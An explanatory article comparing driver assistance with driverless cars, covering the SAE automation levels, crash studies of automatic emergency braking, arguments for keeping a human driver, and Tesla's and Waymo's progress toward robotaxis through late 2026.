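# Driver assistance or driverless cars: helping the human driver, replacing the driver, and what the contest suggests for AI

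## What assistance and autonomy mean in a car

Driving automation uses sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. In simpler forms, a car holds its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front while a person watches the road. In the most advanced form, a taxi carries passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. For more than a decade, carmakers, technology companies and regulators have argued over which kind of car to build and whether selling cars that a person supervises is a good way to develop cars that need no driver.

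Most of them use terms that SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued in January 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 steering on the motorway, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 parking. The level in use at any moment depends on which of these the user has switched on.

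### Three questions

The levels concern the work of driving in traffic: steering, controlling speed, noticing and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. They don't cover decisions about whether to travel or where to go. Three questions about the work of driving are enough to tell the levels apart.

Assistance and autonomy in a car depend on who steers, accelerates and brakes, who watches the road, and who must act when the system fails. Watching the road means noticing something such as a brake light or a traffic cone, working out what it is and reacting to it. Failure includes a broken part, such as a radar unit, but also the car leaving its operating domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and road types in which its makers designed the system to drive. SAE International gives the example of a domain limited to access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic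 and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Outside the operating domain, someone or something else has to take charge. If a person does, the change of control is called a handover or takeover, whether the car alerts the person or the person has to notice the need unprompted.

| Feature | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
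| Crash avoidance feature (Level 0) | Person | Person | Person |
| Driver assistance (Level 1) | Person and system share the work | Person | Person |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | System | Person | Person |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | System | System | Person, within seconds of an alert |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| Full automation (Level 5) | System, wherever a typical driver could go | System | System |

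The largest break in the table is between Level 2 and Level 3, where the machine takes over watching the road. The line between Level 3 and Level 4 has caused more confusion, and clarifying it was a main purpose of the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Level 5 remains a theoretical limit. Taxis from Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, run with no driver but count as Level 4 because they serve only certain areas.

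### One motorway trip, four ways

Suppose a woman is driving to an airport, and her route includes fifty kilometres of motorway (freeway). Halfway along it, cones close her lane for roadworks, and the traffic approaching them has slowed.

Suppose first that her car has only automatic emergency braking. She steers, chooses her speed and spots the cones herself. If she glances down and closes too fast on the car ahead, the system brakes hard, and a second or two later she has full control again. SAE International does not count this as driving automation, because the intervention is momentary and doesn't change her role.

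With partial automation, the car steers and keeps its distance for the whole fifty kilometres, and her work changes from driving to checking. A Level 2 system can recognise only some of what happens on a road. If it misses cones, no alarm sounds, so only she can start the handover. She has to see the cones, realise that the car is not going to move over, and take the wheel at once.

MIT Technology Review's *Proceed with Caution toward the Self-Driving Car* (2013) describes a drive on Interstate 495 near Boston in a Ford Fusion with adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping system that nudged the wheel. This combination was more limited than today's Level 2. The lane-keeping system switched off a couple of times when the painted stripes were too worn for its camera. When the writer kept both hands off the wheel for a few moments, the dashboard displayed an order to put them back. This was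 a simple form of driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether a supervising driver's eyes or hands are where they should be, and alerts the driver if they aren't.

At Level 3 she may look away. Japan's economy ministry, METI, describes a 2026 international standard for motorway systems of this kind, under which the person need not hold the wheel or constantly watch the road. The system now has to detect that the roadworks lie outside its operating domain and alert her early enough for her to respond. SAE International expects it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. She has to stay what SAE calls "receptive", which means she need not monitor the car but must be awake, in the driver's seat and able to drive. SAE also expects her to respond to some failures without any alert, such as a burst tyre. If she ignores the alert, the car may stop in its lane with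 its hazard lights on. Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty hard shoulder, but the definition does not require it.

At Level 4 the driver becomes a passenger and may sleep. If the feature works only on motorways, the car will alert her near her exit so that she can drive the rest of the way. If she sleeps through the alert, the car must stop safely on its own, for instance by leaving the traffic lanes, parking and calling for help. A driverless taxi may have nobody aboard who can drive, so the car must deal with roadworks itself, perhaps with help from a remote worker. In one of SAE's examples of remote assistance, a car that cannot get past unannounced roadworks reports this to a person elsewhere and receives a new path to follow. The car still does the driving. If the remote worker brakes and steers, that is remote driving, which SAE does not count as automation at any level.

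Roadworks were hard for real Level 4 cars too. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that seven Waymo vehicles entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo said in its recall filing that its systems either did not recognise the construction zones or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company stopped its freeway rides, changed the software and resumed in late July. On 5 November three more of its cars drove into a closure on US Route 101. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the Route 101 incidents.

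Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Until then, it had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It kept operating on ordinary streets, so in mid-November 2026 it would take the sleeping passenger to the airport, but not by freeway.

The episode shows that the definition of Level 4 implicitly requires a car to detect when something is wrong, since it can't otherwise bring itself to safety. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it detects no problem and nothing prompts it to stop.

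### Why a higher number does not mean a safer car

SAE International says its level numbers don't imply an order of merit, sophistication or deployment, so a higher level isn't necessarily safer. Manufacturers assign the level according to what they intend the feature to do, and in SAE's view no set of tests could settle it conclusively. People's behavior on the road doesn't change the level either. If someone falls asleep while using a Level 3 system, it is still Level 3, and that person is still the one who must take over. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is ready to grab the wheel, because the finished design doesn't include a test driver.

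The level numbers do not measure technical difficulty either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

The level numbers are most likely to mislead at Level 2. Over fifty uneventful kilometres, a good Level 2 system can feel almost identical to a Level 4 system from the driver's seat, because both steer and keep a constant gap to the next car without the driver's help. They differ only when something goes wrong, because at Level 2 the driver must still notice the problem and respond. Improving the system makes such problems rarer but leaves the driver responsible for handling them.

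Making a Level 2 system err less often need not reduce crashes, because its driver may become less attentive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 miles and the driver misses one such error in a hundred. An error then goes uncaught once in 100,000 miles. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 miles but the driver, having seen so little go wrong, now misses one in ten, there is still one uncaught error in 100,000 miles. Psychologists call this tendency automation complacency, and whether real drivers slacken that much is a question for experiments. The safety of Level 2 depends on both the system and the person watching it, so it can't be judged from the quality of the software alone.

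Level 4 has the advantage of removing that dependence on the driver, but it also removes the driver's chance to rescue the car. Which effect is larger depends on the car and the roads, and only crash records can settle it. In the United States, an important source of these records is the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes involving partial automation or driverless systems, though NHTSA has since amended the reporting thresholds. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* makes clear that companies need not report how many miles their cars have driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

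### Two senses of "replacement"

People who worry about driverless cars replacing drivers may mean either of two things, and the SAE levels address only one of them.

A machine can take over a task. If the woman on her way to the airport owns a car with a Level 4 motorway feature, it can steer for fifty kilometres and give her back half an hour, and nobody loses a wage. She still drives at both ends of the trip, and she may be glad or sorry to give up the part in between. SAE means this kind of change when it distinguishes supporting the driver from replacing the driver. It says features at Levels 1 and 2 "support—but do not replace—a driver", because a person must still do the rest of the driving and supervise.

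A machine can also take over a paid job. Taxi and lorry drivers earn their living by driving, and Level 4 can remove both the work and the income. Waymo, whose taxis have no paid driver at the wheel, provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a company figure that Walford relays. Not all of those trips took a fare from a human driver, since some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Driverless fleets also employ people to dispatch, repair and remotely assist the cars.

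A driver's task and job can change separately. A lorry with partial automation takes over much of the steering, but the driver keeps the job. Remote driving empties the cab, but a person still has both the task and the job, now at a desk. Debates about AI in general make a similar distinction between augmentation, in which a person does or directs a task with a machine's help, and replacement, in which the machine does the task without them. Even Level 2 is hard to classify this way, because the person is formally in charge but the machine does most of what an onlooker would call driving.

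### Three positions

Three views of what to build have competed since the early 2010s. The first is that the person should drive and stay attentive, while the technology warns, brakes or corrects when a crash is near. MIT Technology Review argued in 2013 for something close to this, at least until cars could take over completely, because it thought technology should extend drivers' abilities without doing too much for them. The second view, which Tesla has done most to popularise, is that the person should supervise the machine until it can drive without them. A company sells partial automation widely, improves it with experience from the road, and drops the supervision when the system is good enough. According to NHTSA, millions of vehicles already have Level 2 systems. The third view, Waymo's, is that customers should never have to drive or supervise, so the service begins in a small operating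 domain and grows. Testing was different, and Google's test cars in 2013 still carried a person in case of mishap. Supporters of all three views can accept that a good enough driverless car would be safer than a human driver. They disagree about how to get there, which the cognitive scientist Don Norman had already identified as the problem in a 2007 book quoted by MIT Technology Review: "The difficulty lies in the transition toward full automation".

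### Turning points

- 2013: Google chooses to develop cars that need no driver, in preference to a motorway system that a person would supervise.
- January 2014: SAE International issues the first version of its levels.
- May 2016: A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, dies in a crash in Florida.
- March 2018: An Uber test car with a safety driver aboard strikes and kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.
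- October 2020: Waymo opens rides with no one at the wheel to the general public in the Phoenix area.
- 2021: NHTSA issues the Standing General Order.
- November 2025: Waymo begins carrying the public on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix.
- July 2026: Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, use the federal crash reports to compare Level 4 cars with human drivers.
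- November 2026: California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

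## The case for keeping the person driving

Supporters of this position want the person to keep driving and the car to intervene only when a crash is close. They accept that people look away and brake too late. But they argue that people also cope with a great deal that no engineer foresaw, and that removing the driver removes this ability along with the mistakes. The history of other automated vehicles lends this view some support, and crash statistics support it more strongly.

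### Mindell's argument from history

David Mindell, an MIT historian of engineering who also flies aircraft and has piloted undersea robots, made the historical case in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) summarised it for MIT's news office. Mindell argues that engineers in several fields promised full automation for decades, but the most advanced working systems still have a person somewhere in the network.

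One of his examples is undersea exploration, where engineers long expected the best submersible to roam the sea floor alone. Then communications improved, and a vehicle with even a limited link to the people monitoring it proved more useful than one with none. Early plans for the Apollo programme treated the astronauts as passengers, but they ended up handling many critical functions, including the moon landings, partly because they objected to those plans. Airliners can land themselves in some circumstances, but trained pilots still manage the systems, make small corrections and catch air traffic controllers' mistakes.

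Mindell told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than NASA's, mainly because Soviet technology was less advanced. Digital computers let NASA give its astronauts finer control. Mindell concludes that the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced. He thinks designers should aim for a "perfect 5" on a scale of automation from 1 to 10, based on work by the MIT engineer Tom Sheridan.

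He explains the pattern by arguing that full autonomy assumes engineers have understood the task and its surroundings completely before the trip begins, while people on the spot see things the engineers could not have foreseen. Much of what people contribute is hard to count, because a small correction that prevents a crash leaves no record. Based on all this, Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would find a place in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and that Google's driverless model would not be the most successful.

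This history is an imperfect guide to cars. Astronauts and airline pilots are highly trained, while most motorists have had little training. The commercial pressure to remove the person is also much greater in a taxi, because the driver's wage is a large part of the cost of the ride, whereas the pay of astronauts and airline pilots is small compared with the cost of the vehicle.

The examples also don't clearly show that the person should be driving. A submersible's operator doesn't have to be inside it. An airline pilot with the autopilot on is supervising, which is closer to partial automation than to emergency braking. Mindell wants different levels of autonomy at different moments, under an operator's control, which would allow a car to steer itself for long stretches. His history is evidence for keeping people involved, but it doesn't show whether they should be driving, supervising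 or advising from an office.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota separates the two approaches more sharply, in two projects it runs side by side. In "Chauffeur" the machine drives, while in "Guardian" the person drives and the machine steps in to prevent a crash. New Electronics, a trade magazine, reports an example from Wolfram Burgard, then a vice president at Toyota's research institute. Two cars slightly behind a Guardian car converge on the same lane, threatening a three-car collision, and the Guardian car accelerates out of the way. Ordinary emergency braking would not help, because it monitors the road ahead and can only slow the car.

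According to Burgard, prediction and planning are largely the same in the two projects. A Guardian car would therefore have to forecast where nearby vehicles are going and work out which paths are safe, just as a Chauffeur car would. It would then compare those paths with the one the driver is taking. It would intervene only if the driver's path became dangerous, braking, steering or accelerating until the danger had passed, and then return full control to the driver.

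Guardian also has to work out what the driver intends, a problem Chauffeur avoids. A driver edging towards the lane marking may be falling asleep or giving a cyclist more room. The wheel could move identically in both cases, but a correction that would save a drowsy driver could endanger the cyclist.

Toyota has reason to keep the person driving even in a car that can do all this, because Guardian and Chauffeur need different standards of reliability. When the right action is unclear, a Guardian system can leave the driver to carry on, but a Chauffeur system still has to do something. Toyota does not treat Guardian as a rival to driverless cars, and Burgard said that work on Guardian speeds up work on Chauffeur.

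### How emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a much simpler version of the Guardian idea, and it is already in most new cars. A radar, a camera or both measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision.

In one US government test, a car travelling at 45 mph comes up behind another doing 20 mph. The gap closes at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second, so when the cars are 33 metres apart, they are three seconds from colliding. The system first warns the driver with a light and a sound. It can then add braking force if the driver brakes too gently, and it applies the brakes itself if the driver does nothing.

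Automatic emergency braking can wait for the driver because it reacts so quickly. Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at about 40 km/h, and hard braking on a dry road cuts its speed by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs about 1.4 seconds, and 8 metres of the gap, to slow to the speed of the car in front. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would use up another 17 metres before braking. The system can therefore wait until most drivers would be too late, so it rarely interferes in normal driving.

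The same arithmetic makes high speeds difficult, because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed. On the same assumption, a car approaching a stationary vehicle needs about 48 metres at 62 mph and about 100 metres at 90 mph. The system must reliably identify a real vehicle in its lane from that distance, perhaps in the dark. A false detection makes the car brake hard for no reason with traffic behind it. Performance also depends on the sensors. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that on some BMW models AEB with radar alone worked only up to 35 mph, while a version with radar and a camera worked at all speeds.

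Automatic emergency braking avoids the supervision problem because the driver still does all the driving and has the same reasons to pay attention as in an older car. A rear-end crash now requires both the driver and the system to fail. Partial automation also has a backup, but it is a person with little to do, who can get bored in a way that an electronic system can't.

Drivers might still take more risks because they trust the brakes, and that could cancel the benefit. Studies of real crashes can detect this because crash counts reflect the effects of both the braking and any added carelessness.

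### What the crash studies found

Early researchers could compare cars with AEB to cars of the same model without it, because AEB was an optional extra. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) made this comparison using police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. With additional data, IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) put the reduction in rear-end crashes at 50% for automatic braking and 27% for a warning alone. People who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful drivers to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect.

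PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) is the largest study, and it has a different design. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and the researchers matched these to police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. They did not know how far each car had driven, so they used crashes in which cars were hit from behind as a stand-in for time on the road. A car's own AEB should not affect those crashes. The researchers then calculated the ratio of crashes in which cars hit others from behind to crashes in which they were hit. If that ratio is half as high for cars with AEB as for cars without it, the estimated effect of AEB is 50%.

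Newer cars crash less for many reasons, so the researchers also adjusted for the car's model year, the driver and the road. In the raw counts, cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping had 155 single-vehicle road-departure crashes for every 1,000 times another car hit them from behind, compared with 228 for cars with no lane features, a difference of 32%. After adjustment, PARTS estimated that the features reduced these crashes by only 5%. An effect that small could easily change with a different method. For AEB, the adjusted reduction is still close to half.

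PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same data to examine how badly people were hurt.

| Feature | Crashes counted | Reduction, all severities | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with forward collision warning | Hitting a vehicle from behind | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
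| Lane departure warning alone | One car leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning with lane keeping | One car leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | One car leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

AEB reduced rear-end crashes that killed or seriously injured someone by 41.8%, a smaller reduction than for crashes with milder injuries. This may be because the worst crashes tend to happen at high speed, when AEB has the least time to brake. The pedestrian figures are based on far fewer crashes, and those for deaths and serious injuries are too uncertain to rely on.

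The January study found that AEB had improved, from a 46% reduction in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. It worked less well when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck, although those samples were small. Its effectiveness also fell by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds the equipped vehicle weighed. The figures don't account for whether the driver had the feature switched on. This probably matters most for lane keeping, which some people turn off because it annoys them.

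Supporters of crash avoidance can also point out that continuous assistance has yet to show a similar safety gain. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS said in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that the institute sees no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

### From a pledge to a rule

AEB spread through American cars mostly without a legal requirement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for heavier ones rated at up to 10,000, including large pickups and vans. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that Stellantis had become the last of the 20 to meet the commitment.

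The pledge set a low standard. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass and still hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph. Many current systems do much better. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder test with higher speeds and motorcycle and semitrailer targets.

The federal rule is far more demanding. Congress called for minimum standards in 2021, and NHTSA issued them in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when such a crash is imminent. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them at up to 45 mph. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule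 in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request.

Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the date to September 2031. In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA also asked for evidence on false braking. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

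Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA agrees that nearly all new cars have it, so the dispute is about how well it has to work. The agency's test results are a fair reason for concern about that, though they could also be a reason to keep pressing carmakers.

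### What a backup cannot do

Halving rear-end crashes would prevent far fewer than half of road deaths. NHTSA expected its rule to save at least 360 lives a year, according to Harris and colleagues. That is about 1% of the 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, a figure from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The estimate leaves out lives that existing systems already save, but most fatal crashes are not rear-end collisions.

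Many of these crashes involve a driver who was drunk or reckless. AEB may stop a drunk driver from hitting the car in front, and PARTS found no sign that alcohol or drugs changed the effect of pedestrian braking or lane keeping. But the same person is still driving afterward and may go on to run a red light. A full Guardian system could prevent more kinds of crash, but if a driver kept making dangerous choices, it would have to override them so often that at some point it would be doing the driving.

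This approach also does nothing for people who cannot drive. A better braking system does not help a blind person get to work. When Zoox, a driverless-taxi company, asked NHTSA for permission to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel or pedals, disability groups supported the request. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, lists the American Foundation for the Blind and the American Association of People with Disabilities among the supporters, along with Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Organised labour was among the critics.

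Mindell expected driverless cars in places with well-controlled conditions that change little. He was wrong about this, since Waymo's taxis now drive mostly on ordinary city streets. His broader prediction, that the driverless model would not be the most successful, has held up if success means the number of cars on the road, since nearly every new car has AEB and driverless taxis are still rare. He also asked in 2015 who had demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. Nobody had then, but researchers now have enough driverless miles to test whether driverless cars are safer.

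Mindell's defenders can reply that these services still depend on people. The cars rely on remote assistance, and NHTSA plans new guidance on it, according to Covington. Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks also fits his warning that engineers must foresee everything before the trip begins.

This reply supports the general claim that automated vehicles work best with people in the network, but it gives less support to the claim that the person should be driving. A remote worker who suggests a path around some cones is doing something closer to operating a submersible than to driving a car. The reply's strength also depends on how often the cars need such help. If each worker can look after more cars as the software improves, people do a smaller share of the work, and the comparison with Apollo's astronauts, who landed the spacecraft themselves, becomes harder to defend.

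## The case for supervised automation as a road to driverless cars

Tesla also wants a person watching the road, but only until the car no longer needs one. It sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a partial automation system that can change lanes by itself and works on city streets as well as motorways.

### Why sell it before it is finished

The best argument for Tesla's plan to learn from customers' cars is that a large fleet encounters more rare events. Engineers need examples of a mattress falling off a lorry, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, more than they need another mile of empty motorway. Suppose one such event occurs every ten million miles. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would encounter it five times a year. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.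 If each of those cars drove 5,000 miles a year on the system, they would encounter it about 870 times a year.

These customers also bring in money. More than 75% of the new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription, and Tesla credited FSD with part of the rise in its profit margin on cars. But subscriptions can't cover the cost of development. Even if all 1.74 million customers paid $99 a month, the US price at the start of 2026, they would bring in about $520 million a quarter, while Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter, some of it on humanoid robots.

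Tesla has also sold the cars it hopes to make driverless. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in October 2025 that millions of Teslas would "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to the transcript in CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025). If he is right, driverless cars could appear in thousands of towns within weeks, whereas a taxi company has to buy and equip each car. Tesla says customers benefit while they wait because supervised driving is already safer than ordinary driving, but this claim depends heavily on how the company counts crashes.

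### How customers' driving trains the software

In public talks in 2019 and 2021, Tesla's engineers described how the company collects video from customers' cars, which do not learn by themselves. Software in the car saves a short clip when it detects certain events, called triggers. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, said in 2021 that the company had used 221 triggers in one project, including mismatches between camera and radar readings.

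The car uploads the clip, and engineers collect others like it. They label what the clips show, mostly with software that can use later frames to identify objects in earlier ones, such as a half-hidden shape that turns out two seconds later to be a cyclist. The engineers then retrain the neural network on the new examples and test it. They can also run a new version in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions in a customer's car without controlling the car, and compare those decisions with the driver's. If the results are good, Tesla sends the new version to cars over the air, usually to a small group first.

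Driver interventions are useful triggers because they can mark moments when a person disagreed with the machine, but they are ambiguous. A driver may grab the wheel because the car was about to run a red light, or because they decided to stop for coffee. When the driver doesn't intervene, that is ambiguous too, since they may have missed an error that happened to do no harm.

In early 2024 Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. The network learns partly by imitating human drivers, so clips of good, uneventful driving are also useful.

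Tesla collects clips, retrains its software and releases new versions. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists two AI training centres in Texas, with capacities of more than 90 and 115 megawatts. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement in FSD came from data on customers' driving, because Tesla's neural networks and computing power were growing at the same time.

Waymo's history suggests that the number of miles driven does not decide who reaches driverless operation. Tesla's customers had driven 6 billion miles on supervised FSD by October 2025, according to a summary of that month's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public five years earlier, after driving a tiny fraction of that distance. Tesla's supporters can reply that Waymo made the problem easier with detailed maps and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser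 pulses, and that Tesla's camera-based cars will be cheaper. They may be right about cost, but with this reply they concede that a company can reach driverless operation without millions of customers.

### A decade of forecasts

Musk has repeatedly said that unsupervised driving was close. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in 2020, but neither happened.

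In 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In October, by VectorShift's summary, he narrowed the forecast to 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by year-end, with no safety drivers in large parts of Austin, Texas. When the year ended, Tesla was carrying passengers in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car.

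Some customers paid for FSD because they relied on dates that Tesla then missed, though the missed dates don't show that the method fails. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with its Hardware 3 computer, which it fitted from 2019 until about 2023, cannot support unsupervised driving, so a software update alone will not make these cars driverless. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company skipped a question shareholders asked in October 2026 about when owners would learn whether they would get a free upgrade.

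On the same call Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the current forecast, which is that the software now in the robotaxis will reach customers' cars with version 15 of FSD, "somewhere around Q2 next year". As of early December 2026, every Tesla owner who uses FSD still has to supervise it.

### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

The first Teslas to run without supervision belonged to the company. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). An employee called a safety monitor sat in the front of each car and, according to Electrek, kept a finger on a kill switch. The cars were ordinary Model Ys, but Notebookcheck reported that they ran a separate, closed branch of the FSD software.

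Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. At first it moved them into a second car that followed the taxi. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla later dropped the second car and kept only occasional remote control. Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July.

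The service was still patchy that summer, as Insurance Journal reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). By late July, paying passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them (about 15%) without a monitor in the car. But by 20 August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

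On 3 September Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi with no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records the start of service and opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car.

Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile the same day, and the total was close to two million by the end of the month. On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. It probably does, because Musk had said in July that mileage was growing by more than 10% a week. At 10%, the unsupervised total would have been around six million by 2 December, and reaching 10 million would have taken growth of roughly 20% a week.

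### How many cars, and how much remote help

No public count gives the exact number of Teslas carrying passengers with no employee aboard, but several come close. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the number of robotaxis, and IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) gives totals from the Texas vehicle register. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) compares the register with the cars that riders have logged.

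| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Tesla robotaxis, NHTSA estimate | 1,000 |
| 19 November | Tesla driverless cars on the Texas register | 1,507 |
| 29 November | Cybercabs on the Texas register | 1,107 |
| 29 November | Cybercabs that riders have logged | 518 |
| 2 December | Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet, crowd-sourced tracker | More than 1,300 |

The register overstates the size of the service, because some registered cars may not be in use. The tracker's total is probably a little high too, because it includes Tesla's Bay Area taxis, which still have a safety driver. Tesla most likely has between several hundred and 1,300 driverless cars in service, nearly all in Texas and Florida.

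Many of Tesla's unsupervised cars seem to have been idle for much of the day. Together they covered about 37,000 miles a day in September, which 250 taxis could manage at 150 miles each. In mid-November, Waymo had 1,321 cars on the Texas register and Tesla had 1,507. Yet *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally in late October, although Tesla had passed it in Austin for one week.

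In March 2026 Tesla told Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating the industry, that its remote workers may take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, TechSpot reports. Waymo told him that its remote workers never drive the cars. About 70 Waymo workers are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

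Motorhead found five federal crash reports in which a remote Tesla worker was driving, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the taxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. As Motorhead accepts, a car that people sometimes drive remotely at walking pace can still be Level 4 if it can always stop safely by itself, but people are still finishing some of the trips.

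### Mapped roads and watched eyes

General Motors and Ford also sell partial automation, but they restrict where a driver may let go of the wheel. GM's Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, allows hands-free driving only on roads that GM has mapped, mostly divided highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes, and a light bar on the wheel glows green while the system is steering. If the driver looks away for too long, the bar flashes. The car then adds further alerts, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it slows to a stop. Ford's BlueCruise, which followed in 2021, works similarly on stretches of divided highway that Ford has approved and calls Blue Zones.

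Tesla also uses a camera to check that drivers are watching, so the clearer difference is where the systems operate. GM and Ford focus on divided highways, which have no oncoming traffic, few pedestrians and no traffic lights. The system therefore encounters fewer kinds of unexpected events, and the supervising driver has fewer to catch. But this focus means GM and Ford give up most of what they could learn about city streets.

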